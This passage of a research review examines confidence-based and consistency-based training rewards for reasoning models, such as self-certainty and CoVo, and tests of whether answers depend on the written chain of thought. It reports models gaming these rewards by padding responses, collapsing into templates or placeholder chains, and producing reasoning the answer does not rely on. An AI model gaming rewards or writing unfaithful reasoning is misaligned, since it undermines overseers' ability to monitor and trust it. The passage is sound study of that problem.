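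Certainty also varied with the kind of token. Digits, mathematical symbols and formatting scored higher than words in all five models, and the later pieces of a split word scored higher than its first piece. A chain with more numbers and formatting can therefore get a higher reward, even if its reasoning is no better and the model makes no more use of it.

How a model was trained can affect when its confidence becomes informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways: imitation of a stronger model's correct chains, GRPO with gold rewards, and distillation, in which the stronger model guides each token of the student's own chains. They measured confidence before, during and after the chain. The AUROC in the table shows how well confidence before the chain predicted whether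 the majority answer would be right.

| Training | AUROC before the chain | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Gold rewards | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After training with gold rewards, the model's confidence was almost the same at the start of correct and incorrect chains and diverged later, once it had committed to an approach. After distillation, the pattern reversed partway through, and the model became more confident in incorrect chains than in correct ones. Training the distilled model for confidence might therefore reward its mistakes.

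The late separation under gold rewards is consistent with the model working out its answers in the chain, but it doesn't establish this, because Li and colleagues measured confidence in the next token, not in an answer. Their score before the chain shows only how sure the model was about its first word, and the model could already have favoured an answer. Forcing the model to answer at the same positions would show whether it did. None of their models was trained on a confidence reward, so the study cannot show how such a reward would change these patterns.

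### The case that models use their chains more

Zhao and colleagues argue that confidence training encourages a model to write explanations for its own use. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. The system prompt asked for Python code and did not mention reasoning. The model first learned to write valid code, then began to write a plan before the code. A version trained on mathematics also tended to reason before writing code. When a prompt asked for reasoning inside a JSON block, it often reasoned in ordinary text before filling in the block.

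This could mean the code depends more on the written plan. A plan adds predictable text, and it can also raise the reward on the code by making the code easier to predict. If the model relies on the plan to choose its algorithm, removing or changing the plan should change the program.

But Zhao and colleagues did not report a test of this kind. To measure the change, they sorted the model's outputs on ten LiveCodeBench programming questions at successive stages of training into invalid code, code without reasoning and code with reasoning. After training on mathematics, the model's LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with the confidence reward but fell to 8.5% with gold rewards. Some of that gap may come from differences in following instructions, since in their examples the gold-trained model sometimes returned an empty template or refused to answer.

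The paper's examples show that a written plan is weak evidence that the answer depends on it. One problem asks how many passengers are older than 60, given strings that encode each passenger's age. The confidence-trained model wrote a four-step plan and then a short function. The gold-trained model wrote exactly the same function with no plan, so the problem did not require one, though the confidence-trained model may still have needed its plan. In the JSON example, the gold-trained model also reasoned before answering, inside the field provided for it, so the two models differed mainly in where they reasoned and how much.

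Training also made the model write more explanation after the code, which cannot have influenced the code because the model had already written it. In an example from step 50 of training, the model wrote a five-step plan, a program and a three-part explanation, and concluded that the program should work. As printed, the program would crash on its first query because it tries to split a single number into four. The reward evidently favours explanatory text whether or not it helps.

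A perturbation test would be simple to run. In the passenger problem, a researcher could change 60 to 65 in the plan, leave the question unchanged and have the model write the code again. If the new code compared ages with 65, it would depend on the plan. The researcher could test the claim directly by comparing how often this happens before training, after training and in the gold-trained model.

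### When the chain becomes padding

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that a model can raise its reward by writing text that doesn't help it answer. They usually computed self-certainty with the current version of the model, but in this run they used a fixed copy of the original. After about 100 updates, the model had learned to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its response. This raised the average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their runs.

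How a reward handles length affects the kind of text a model learns to write. *PRISM* (2026) describes a related reward, trajectory entropy, as the total log-probability of a response. Every extra token lowers this total, and when Zhao and colleagues used it, responses quickly became very short. Dividing the total by length made responses longer, because a model can raise its average by adding predictable tokens. Entropy minimisation made one small model repeat the same character whatever the prompt. In a larger model, entropy minimisation and self-certainty reached about the same peak accuracy, but accuracy then declined under entropy minimisation and stayed near its peak under self-certainty.

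Longer runs and other starting models have been less kind to self-certainty. He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell under every label-free reward of this type that they tested, and that the timing depended mostly on the original model. Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Intuitor, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards, including self-certainty and token entropy. By step 100, the results looked quite different from those with gold rewards:

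| Measure | Near the start | Confidence rewards | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Zhao and colleagues saw nearly the opposite on code. The starting models may explain much of the difference, because Jin and colleagues' model already wrote very long chains before this training, while Zhao and colleagues' model often wrote code straight away. Jin and colleagues also left out the penalty for drifting from the original model. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics-trained model, removing that penalty lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 15.3% to 8.1%.

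The loss of reasoning words is more worrying than shorter chains, which alone do not show that answers depend less on the written reasoning. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, argue that confidence rewards discourage words such as "however" and "because", which tend to appear where several continuations are plausible. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also lists missing transition words among the late effects of entropy minimisation. A model that rarely writes "however" has fewer chances to reconsider, so its first idea may more often become its final answer.

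Joarder and colleagues also found that rewarding self-certainty alone eventually reduced a model's responses to templates of about 100 tokens. In an extended run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems fell to 0%. If a model writes the same template for every question, the template contains no information specific to any one of them, so any correct answer would have to come from the question itself, without help from the chain.

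### Confident repetition

Lu and colleagues give the clearest example of confidence and accuracy separating. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor and tested it on the MATH benchmark:

| Training step | Self-certainty | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.03 | 0.0957 | 73.43% |
| 80 | 61.54 | 0.0280 | 0% |

The size of the fall varied. In another comparison in the same paper, Intuitor dropped only from 69.7% to 62.7%. Some of the fall to zero could also come from responses that hit the 3,072-token limit before giving an answer. A missing answer counts as wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model uses its chain.

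One of their examples shows what the reasoning looked like late in training. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that result. The correct sums are 220 and 284. At step 20, the model solved the problem in 2,691 tokens. At step 115, it took 3,641 tokens and got it wrong. It calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but then left 142 out of its list of divisors. It checked the list several times without noticing, added up the remaining numbers to get 78, and continued from there. Its self-certainty was higher than at step 20, at 101.60 compared with 93.74. (Lu and colleagues computed these scores at a lower sampling temperature than was used in training.)

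The reasoning is unsound, but the answer still seems to depend on it. The missing divisor changed the first sum, and the model carried the wrong sum into the rest of the problem. A model that ignored its chain might have recalled the right answer, since 220 and 284 are a famous pair, each equal to the sum of the other's proper divisors. The repeated checks probably contributed nothing. Cutting them would have left the answer the same, and the early-answering test would place the commitment point earlier in the chain, even though the answer still depended on the faulty list of divisors.

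A chain that collapses into a fixed template contains nothing useful for the answer to depend on, but one that collapses into repetition can still determine the answer, even if the repeated text doesn't affect it. Researchers therefore need to test models at their peak accuracy as well as after collapse.

Lu and colleagues' own method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), tries to prevent the collapse. It sorts each response's tokens by certainty and takes ten 100-token windows from the ranking, which overlap or are spaced more widely depending on the response's length. A response beats another if its average certainty is higher in at least eight windows, so a few very confident passages are not enough to win. It earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible responses. Training skips responses shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every response has the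 same reward.

With SIF, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.19% across 12 benchmarks at the end of training, compared with 34.48% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint and 36.09% for gold rewards. Training on fewer responses alone did not have the same effect. When Lu and colleagues randomly discarded 40% of Intuitor's responses, Qwen3-1.7B still fell from 72.74% to 15.14% on MATH. SIF's minimum length keeps it from rewarding 100-token templates, but a 550-token response can earn the same reward whether or not the model uses the text to reach its answer.

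## Rewards that favour chains which settle early

A confidence reward encourages an early guess only if the guess makes the rest of the chain easier to predict. CoVo (consistency and volatility), a label-free reward that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, rewards early settling directly. A chain gets a higher reward if the model favours the chain's final answer from an early point and keeps favouring it. Zhang and colleagues chose this reward because correct chains, unlike incorrect ones, seemed to show this pattern.

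### How CoVo scores a chain

The training program samples 16 chains for a question and collects their distinct final answers as candidates. It splits each chain into T steps, for example at line breaks. State i consists of the question and the first i steps, so state 0 is the question alone and the last state lacks only the final step. At each state s, the program measures how far the model is from giving each candidate answer y:

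$$d(s, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})$$

An answer's distance is the average negative log-probability of its tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, its distance is 0.46. The nearest candidate is the one with the smallest distance.

Consistency is the share of states at which the chain's own final answer is the nearest candidate. Volatility is the index of the last state at which some other candidate is nearer, divided by T, or 0 if there is no such state. The simpler of CoVo's two rewards, the linear one, subtracts volatility from consistency and averages the result over all chains with the same final answer.

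Suppose that chains A and B from the early-answering example each have five steps, and that the nearest candidates are as follows:

| Chain | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Consistency | Volatility | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, final answer 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, final answer 84 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 84 | 84 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Chain A gets the maximum score even though the model had already settled on its answer after reading only the question. Chain B changed the model's answer from 72 to 84 but scores 0. A chain that settled one state later than B would score −0.4.

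CoVo's accuracy on MATH-500 is close to that of the alternatives:

| Model | Before training | CoVo | Majority voting (TTRL) | Gold reward (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0% | 51.2% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 78.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

For each model, the three trained versions differ by at most four questions out of 500.

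### The match with early answering

Consistency is almost the same as the share of forced answers that match the final one in an early-answering test. If the nearest candidate were always the answer that the model would give when forced, and all steps had the same length, the area over the curve would be:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \text{consistency} - \frac{1 - S_0}{2T}$$

Here S₀ is 1 if the question alone gives the final answer and 0 otherwise. The last term appears because the test also includes the full chain, which CoVo leaves out. Chain A has an AOC of 0 and chain B an AOC of 0.5. Raising consistency therefore lowers measured dependence by nearly the same amount. Volatility corresponds to the commitment point, which comes right after the last state at which another candidate is nearer. The linear reward therefore favours an early commitment point as well as a low AOC.

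The match is inexact because CoVo ranks sampled candidate answers by likelihood instead of having the model generate one. After reading only the question, a model might give 8 a probability of 0.3, 12 a probability of 0.02 and 15 a probability of 0.01. If forced to answer at that point, it would most often generate 8. But if no rollout ended in 8, CoVo would treat 12 as the model's current answer, and chains ending in 12 would look settled from the start.

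Averaging over tokens can also change the ranking of answers. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.2 has a distance of 1.61. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a distance of 0.84. The three-token answer therefore counts as nearer, although its total probability is 0.08.

Consistency also does not measure how large the lead is. If the chain in the first example raises the probability of 12 from 0.02 to 0.98, its consistency can still be 1. On the log-probability measure of Swaroop and colleagues, the same change is an increase of 3.9, which is a large contribution. Consistency depends on the number of rivals too, so it can rise during training just because the rollouts end in fewer different answers. Comparisons of a model before and after training should therefore keep the candidates fixed.

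An answer that settles early may still change if someone alters the chain. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), researchers chose 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer. At each point, they inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and named a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave that wrong answer 64.4% of the time and the correct one only 32.2% of the time. Training with CoVo could therefore lower measured dependence on the chain more in an early-answering test than in a perturbation test.

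### The vector reward

Zhang and colleagues preferred a second version of the reward, because one unusual chain can distort the linear average. This version turns each chain into an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward for a group of G chains with the same answer is the length of the average arrow:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i\big)\right\|$$

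If all the chains in a group have the same volatility, their arrows point in the same direction and the reward is their mean consistency, whether the shared volatility is 0.1 or 0.8. A group containing only chain B would get 0.4, whereas the linear reward would give it 0.

Volatility has little effect on the vector reward even when it varies. It lies between 0 and 1, so two arrows are at most one radian apart, and the reward is always at least cos(0.5), or about 88%, of mean consistency. For a group of one chain like A and one like B, mean consistency is 0.70 and the vector reward is 0.69. The vector reward is therefore close to one minus the group's average AOC.

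This conflicts with the claim in the paper's Appendix B that the vector reward, like the linear reward, always falls when a chain's volatility rises. For example, two chains that both have a consistency of 0.6, with volatilities of 0.2 and 0.6, get a reward of 0.6 × cos(0.2), or 0.588. If the first chain's volatility rises to 0.6 and its consistency stays the same, the reward rises to 0.6. The proof relies on the assumption that the chain whose volatility rises is already more volatile than the rest of its group, or becomes so by a wide margin. That may be true of an outlier, but not in general.

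The vector version therefore removes most of the penalty specifically for changing the answer late, but it still rewards favouring the final answer at as many states as possible, including the one that contains only the question.

### Do correct chains settle early?

Zhang and colleagues found that correct chains were much more consistent and less volatile than incorrect ones. On MMLU, average consistency was 0.82 for correct chains and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, it was 0.89 and 0.27. On MATH-500, average volatility was 0.27 for correct chains and 0.82 for incorrect ones. By the early-answering test, it was mostly the correct chains that looked post-hoc.

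*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the source of their distance measure, reports different timing. It plots how chains approach the answer options on multiple-choice questions. With Llama-3.1-70B on 50 algebra problems, incorrect chains usually reached their answers sooner than correct ones. Under one reasoning method, the incorrect chains converged 20% to 40% of the way through and the correct ones only in the last fifth.

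However, Zhou and colleagues also found that the intermediate states of correct chains agreed with the final answer more often. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns how close the model is to an answer and the second concerns which answer is closest. In a correct chain, the model may slightly favour the right option from the beginning but become sure of it only at the end. CoVo would give that chain a high reward, even if most of the calculation came late.

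Wrong answers can settle early too. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports a similar ranking of answer options in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons about images. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the chain and stayed ahead. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) associates early confidence with flawed reasoning.

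Some correct chains also change course for good reason. One problem in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives three corners of a parallelogram and asks for x + y, where (x, y) is the fourth corner and x is greater than 7. The solution first heads toward (6, −1), rejects it because 6 is too small, and then uses another method to reach (8, 9), which gives the correct sum of 17. If another rollout had ended in 5, the sum from the failed attempt, much of the chain would probably have been closer to 5 than to 17. CoVo would then have counted those states against the chain, even though it went on to correct the mistake.

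Easy questions could explain much of the gap between correct and incorrect chains. Models answer easy questions correctly more often, and they also need less of the chain to do so. Suppose a model writes 100 chains for easy questions and 100 for hard ones, and that consistency depends only on the type of question:

| Questions | Correct chains | Incorrect chains | Consistency of every chain |
|---|---|---|---|
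| Easy | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |

Correct chains then have an average consistency of 0.77 and incorrect ones 0.28. These averages look much like the MMLU result, even though consistency does not indicate which chains are correct within either type. CoVo has to choose between answers to the same question, so the relevant comparison is between correct and incorrect chains for the same question, but Zhang and colleagues report averages pooled across questions.

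### Choosing stable chains at inference

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They kept the first 75% of a chain, let the model write a new ending and checked whether the original answer reappeared. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, using only problems for which a model had given both correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers reappeared more often than incorrect ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. For gpt-oss-120b on olympiad-level science problems, the rates were 66.0% for correct answers and 22.3% for incorrect ones. The smallest gap was 45.0% against 37.5%.

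So differences between questions explain only part of the gap between correct and wrong answers. Correct answers reappeared more often on easier problems, while the rate for wrong answers depended only weakly on difficulty. Some of the remaining gap may come from how common each answer is. If the new endings completely ignored the first 75% of the chain, an answer would reappear as often as it occurs among all rollouts, and a correct answer is often more common than any single wrong one.

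The cut also comes late, at 75% of the chain. Chain B settles at 60%, so its answer should reappear after the cut about as reliably as chain A's. Prefix consistency therefore supports trusting answers that are stable once most of the reasoning is written, but not preferring answers that the model favours before it starts.

Iwase and colleagues use the method only at inference, to give reliable answers more weight in a vote. In their strongest weighting, an answer that reappears counts eight times as much as one that does not. They also prove a result for the simple case of one correct and one incorrect answer. If correct answers reappear at a rate r_C and incorrect ones at r_W, a weighted vote over enough samples finds the correct answer when its share of the rollouts exceeds:

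$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, the correct answer needs a share of just over 25%, compared with 50% in an ordinary vote.

Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, have a model write several versions of each step and keep the one with the highest self-certainty, the score that Intuitor uses as a reward. On MATH-500, correct chains had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the first steps onwards, though this comparison also pools easy and hard questions. Choosing among 16 versions of each of the first three steps, and writing the rest normally, gave most of the method's improvement in accuracy.

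Self-certainty measures how predictable the wording is, so a confident first step may just be a clear plan, written before the model has settled on an answer. If choosing a different opening makes the final answer more accurate, the answer probably depends on the opening.

Both methods change which chains and answers get selected but leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the model can't learn to look stable. That risk arises only when stability is rewarded in training.

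### When training rewards the pattern

Before training, early settling may be a sign that the model can answer correctly. Once training rewards early settling, the model can also settle early on a guess. If a five-step chain states its final answer in the first step and keeps it, that answer will probably be nearest from state 1 onwards. The chain then has a consistency of at least 0.8 and a volatility of 0, which gives a linear reward of at least 0.8. A chain that reaches the same answer at state 3 gets a reward of 0.

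CoVo also favours the answer the model leans towards before it reasons. State 0 is identical for every chain on a question, so the answer the model favours from the question alone starts with an advantage of 1/T in consistency. Suppose this answer is 12, and two of eight chains favour it at every state. The other six start with 12, calculate carefully and switch to 15 at state 3. A majority vote would reward 15, but CoVo gives the two chains ending in 12 a linear reward of 1 and the six ending in 15 a reward of 0.

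Zhang and colleagues criticise majority voting because a model can exploit it by answering 0 to every problem. Yet a model that favours 0 as soon as it reads the question would also earn CoVo's maximum reward for that answer, as long as at least one rollout ended differently. Still, in their runs, CoVo's rewards reliably identified correct answers throughout training and were more stable than majority-vote rewards. This is good evidence against a rapid collapse, at least over one pass through the data. But the paper reports no early-answering test before and after training, so it does not show whether the model's answers began to settle earlier.

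An experiment with a related reward suggests what can go wrong. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, wanted to shorten chains without losing accuracy. They had noticed that chains in which uncertainty fell steadily tended to be shorter. Their entropy-trend reward measures the entropy H_t of the next token after each step t and rewards every fall:

$$R = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{1-\gamma^{\,T-t+1}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(H_{t-1} - H_t\big)$$

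With their setting of γ = 0.9, a fall between the first two steps of a five-step chain is worth 3.4 times as much as an equal fall between the last two. But the full method pays this reward only if the final answer is correct, and a wrong answer gets −1. Xiong and colleagues also trained a version without that condition, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Training | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per MATH-500 response |
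|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 80.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% | 24.2% | 4,200 |
| Entropy trend, correct answers only | 87.5% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 37.4% | 1,500 |
| Entropy trend alone | 65.0% | 23.3% | 78.6% | 29.8% | 700 |

With the gold answers, rewarding an early fall in uncertainty went along with better results in mathematics. Without them, the chains became much shorter still and accuracy fell on all three sets of mathematics problems. The model had apparently found ways to become certain without solving the problem. This shows that a useful pattern can stop being useful once a model is trained to produce it, but it is not a direct test of CoVo, because the reward is based on uncertainty about the next token, not about the answer.

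A more favourable result comes from diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many rounds, giving a provisional answer after each one. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) group these answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. Their label-free reward is the negative of this entropy, so it is highest when the answer never changes. It improved results on Countdown, a set of number puzzles, by an average of 24.7%. Adding a reward for correct answers raised this only slightly, to 25.3%.

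Stability may be more valuable in diffusion models because they often lose correct answers. On GSM8K, one model had the correct answer at some point on 80.5% of problems but ended with it on 68.5%. Ordinary reasoning models seem to do this less. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, only 3.4% of newly sampled chains had a correct answer early and finished with a wrong one. A diffusion model also revises its reasoning and answer together, so a stable answer does not show that the model ignored reasoning it had already written.

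### What limits the pressure in CoVo

The most important safeguard is that all chains with the same final answer share one reward. Suppose five chains end in 12 and each would score 0 alone. If one of them instead opens with a guess and scores 0.8, the group's linear reward rises to 0.16, and all five chains receive it. The guessing chain still raises its own reward, but by 0.16 instead of 0.8, and it gains no advantage over the four chains that calculated the same answer. Sharing protects much less when only one or two chains reach an answer, and it does nothing about the advantage that state 0 gives to the model's first impression.

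Zhang and colleagues also exclude questions on which every rollout gives the same answer. This removes many of the easiest questions and stops training on a question once the model's answers to it converge, but by then the model may already have learned to settle early.

The last component, the curiosity bonus, rewards steps to which the model assigns low probability. It adds the average negative log-probability of each step's tokens and subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from a uniform distribution. This discourages the predictable padding that whole-output confidence rewards encourage. (The pseudocode in the appendix omits the minus sign from the first part, which would reward likely text instead.) After CoVo training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote more varied chains than it did after gold-reward training. But the bonus does not depend on the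 answer, so a model could settle on 12 immediately and still earn the bonus by writing several unusual paragraphs that don't affect that answer.

The penalty for drifting from the original model is unlikely to help much either, since its coefficient is only 0.0001. A more targeted change would be to leave the early states out of the score. If CoVo counted only the last two of the five states, chains A and B would both have a consistency of 1. The reward would still favour answers that hold steady near the end, which is the kind of stability that prefix consistency supports, but it would no longer score a chain lower for taking three steps to reach its answer.

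## What training experiments have measured, with and without gold answers

The most direct experiment would run an early-answering or perturbation test on a model before and after training with a consensus or confidence reward, and compare the results with those from a copy trained on gold answers. A limited literature search found no such study for any label-free reward, though one may exist. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from label-free runs that measured something close to dependence and from before-and-after tests of models trained on gold answers.

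### What label-free runs have measured instead

The ratings that Ye and colleagues collected for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025 come closest. Besides whether the reasoning supported the answer, the evaluator judged its correctness and informativeness, both after majority voting and with the answer tokens masked (OM-GRPO):

| Rating | Majority voting | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is correct | 77.8% | 89.3% |
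| The reasoning is informative | 68.9% | 81.0% |
| The reasoning supports the answer | 50.0% | 80.0% |

The largest gap is in ratings of how well the reasoning supports the answer, which is where a learned shortcut should appear. But Ye and colleagues give no ratings for the original model or for one trained on gold answers, so it is unclear whether majority voting weakened this support or OM-GRPO strengthened it.

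In another of their experiments, the answer clearly stopped depending on the chain. They trained a model on open-ended writing tasks and rewarded low entropy in the answer alone. For nearly every prompt, the model learned to answer with three dots, which are very predictable and require no reasoning about the task. When they masked the gradient on answer tokens, the writing scores fell at first but later recovered.

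In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared gold, majority-vote and self-certainty rewards on 1,024 training problems. Self-certainty training collapsed in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only to a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. These results concern accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether answers depended on written reasoning before the collapse.

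Rahman and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the chain supports the answer, which they call faithfulness. They did this mainly for models trained on gold answers to only eight problems. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Many of the Llama model's correct answers followed chains that did not support them, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that it had memorised answers. That is plausible with eight problems, but they did not test it by cutting or altering the chains.

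### A before-and-after test with gold answers

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did test models before and after training, using gold rewards. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a form of early answering. They cut a chain of T tokens after every token k and calculate p_k, the probability that the model gives its original answer at that point. They then compare p_k with p_T, the probability after the full chain:

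$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, which here are the original answer and anything else. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average distance of two distributions P and Q from their midpoint M:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

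With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Chain B from the early-answering example gave its final answer in 20%, 20%, 80% and 100% of forced answers at the four cuts after the start. Treating these shares as probabilities gives divergences of 0.61, 0.61, 0.11 and 0, so Chain B's CIR is about 0.33. Chain A gave its final answer every time at those cuts, so its CIR is 0.

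The main experiment used an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle and problem generators that can score answers automatically. The tasks included matrix manipulation, number puzzles, geometry and word sorting. Yu and colleagues chose tasks the model could partly solve, then used GRPO to train a separate copy of the model on each task, using 20,000 problems and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

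CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rarely rose on tasks where it started low, and the correlation between initial and final values was 0.40. Training with gold answers therefore does not guarantee that a model will come to depend on its chain of thought, or even keep depending on it.

Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near 0 as meaning that the model had effectively decided on its answer before writing the chain. That interpretation is too strong, because CIR is also 0 when the answer's probability is 0.2 at every cut. In that case the chain contributed nothing, but the answer was still unlikely when the chain ended, and the model selected it only while writing the answer itself.

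A second experiment helps explain the low scores. Yu and colleagues trained more copies on the same tasks but had them answer immediately, with no chain. On tasks where CIR had ended below 0.15 and a reader could learn little about the answer from the chains, the reasoning models were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than these copies. On tasks where the chains scored well on either measure, the reasoning models were about 18 points more accurate. Many of the tasks evidently did not require written reasoning, so the reward could improve the model's direct answers without making it rely on the chain.

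The reasoning chains often became emptier. On matrix manipulation, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy could rise while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. In the most extreme example, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, and by the end its chain consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in the prompt. The model must have worked out any correct answer after that chain directly from the puzzle.

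### When gold rewards increase dependence

Yu and colleagues found that CIR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. This cannot be a precise threshold, because when they trained on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Across all 40 tasks, the correlation between gains in accuracy and gains in CIR was also only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

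The MATH result fits the idea that a model learns to use its chain when it can't get the reward without it. Competition problems are hard to answer in one step, and the model's chains became longer and more detailed during training. Model size may matter too. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended training with a low CIR on most tasks, and its accuracy and CIR were more closely related than in the larger models.

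The model's habits before reinforcement learning also made a large difference. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with a CIR near 0 and first taught a model to imitate worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained it only on the reasoning text, not on the final answers. They then applied the same gold reward as before:

| Worked examples | Approximate CIR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
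| 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| 64 or 512 | 0.4 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked examples but reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Every run used the same gold reward, so these models could evidently have used a chain, but the reward alone did not lead them to do so. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR.

One objection to CIR is that cutting a chain removes information, so the score may reflect sensitivity to missing text instead of reliance on the reasoning. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore shuffles the steps and keeps all of them. But an answer that needs information from the chain, in any order, still causally depends on it. The objection matters more for claims about whether the model follows the argument step by step.

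### Swapping chains between images

*Of Chains and Gains* describes a perturbation test on models that take an image, write about its quality and then score it. The researchers trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with human quality ratings as the gold answers. They then replaced the written reasoning for each image with reasoning the same model had written for another image. If the score depends on the reasoning, it should reflect the other image's quality.

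The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images. One reward was for scores close to the human rating, and the other was for ranking pairs of images correctly.

| Model | Own chain | Swapped chain, compared with the image shown | Swapped chain, compared with the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
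| 7B, closeness reward | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| 7B, ranking reward | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, closeness reward | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, both models scored whatever image the chain of thought described. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models mostly scored the image they were given, while the larger model's scores still depended considerably on the chain of thought.

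The results differed when the researchers replaced each chain with meaningless filler tokens. The original 7-billion-parameter model's correlation rose by 0.050, and the trained models' correlations on this set changed by at most 0.013. So the original model did not need its chain to reach its original correlation, but it followed a misleading one. Training mostly taught the smaller model not to follow the misleading text.

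The chains nevertheless became more useful. When the original 7-billion-parameter model was given chains from the version trained with the closeness reward, its correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876. The trained model gained little from these better chains, scoring 0.879 with the original model's chains and 0.893 with its own. An improvement in the chains after training is therefore not evidence that the trained model's answers depend on them more.

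This outcome may be unusually likely in image rating, because the model still has access to the image after writing the chain, and judging quality doesn't require a long calculation. But as in mathematics, the reward depends only on the final answer.

### Easier to monitor without depending more

Training can also make a chain easier to monitor, for reasons unrelated to whether the answer depends on it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with gold rewards for up to 800 steps. They put hints in the prompts and had another model read the chains to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score chiefly measures disclosure. It multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears, so catching 70%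 and clearing 80% gives a score of 0.56.

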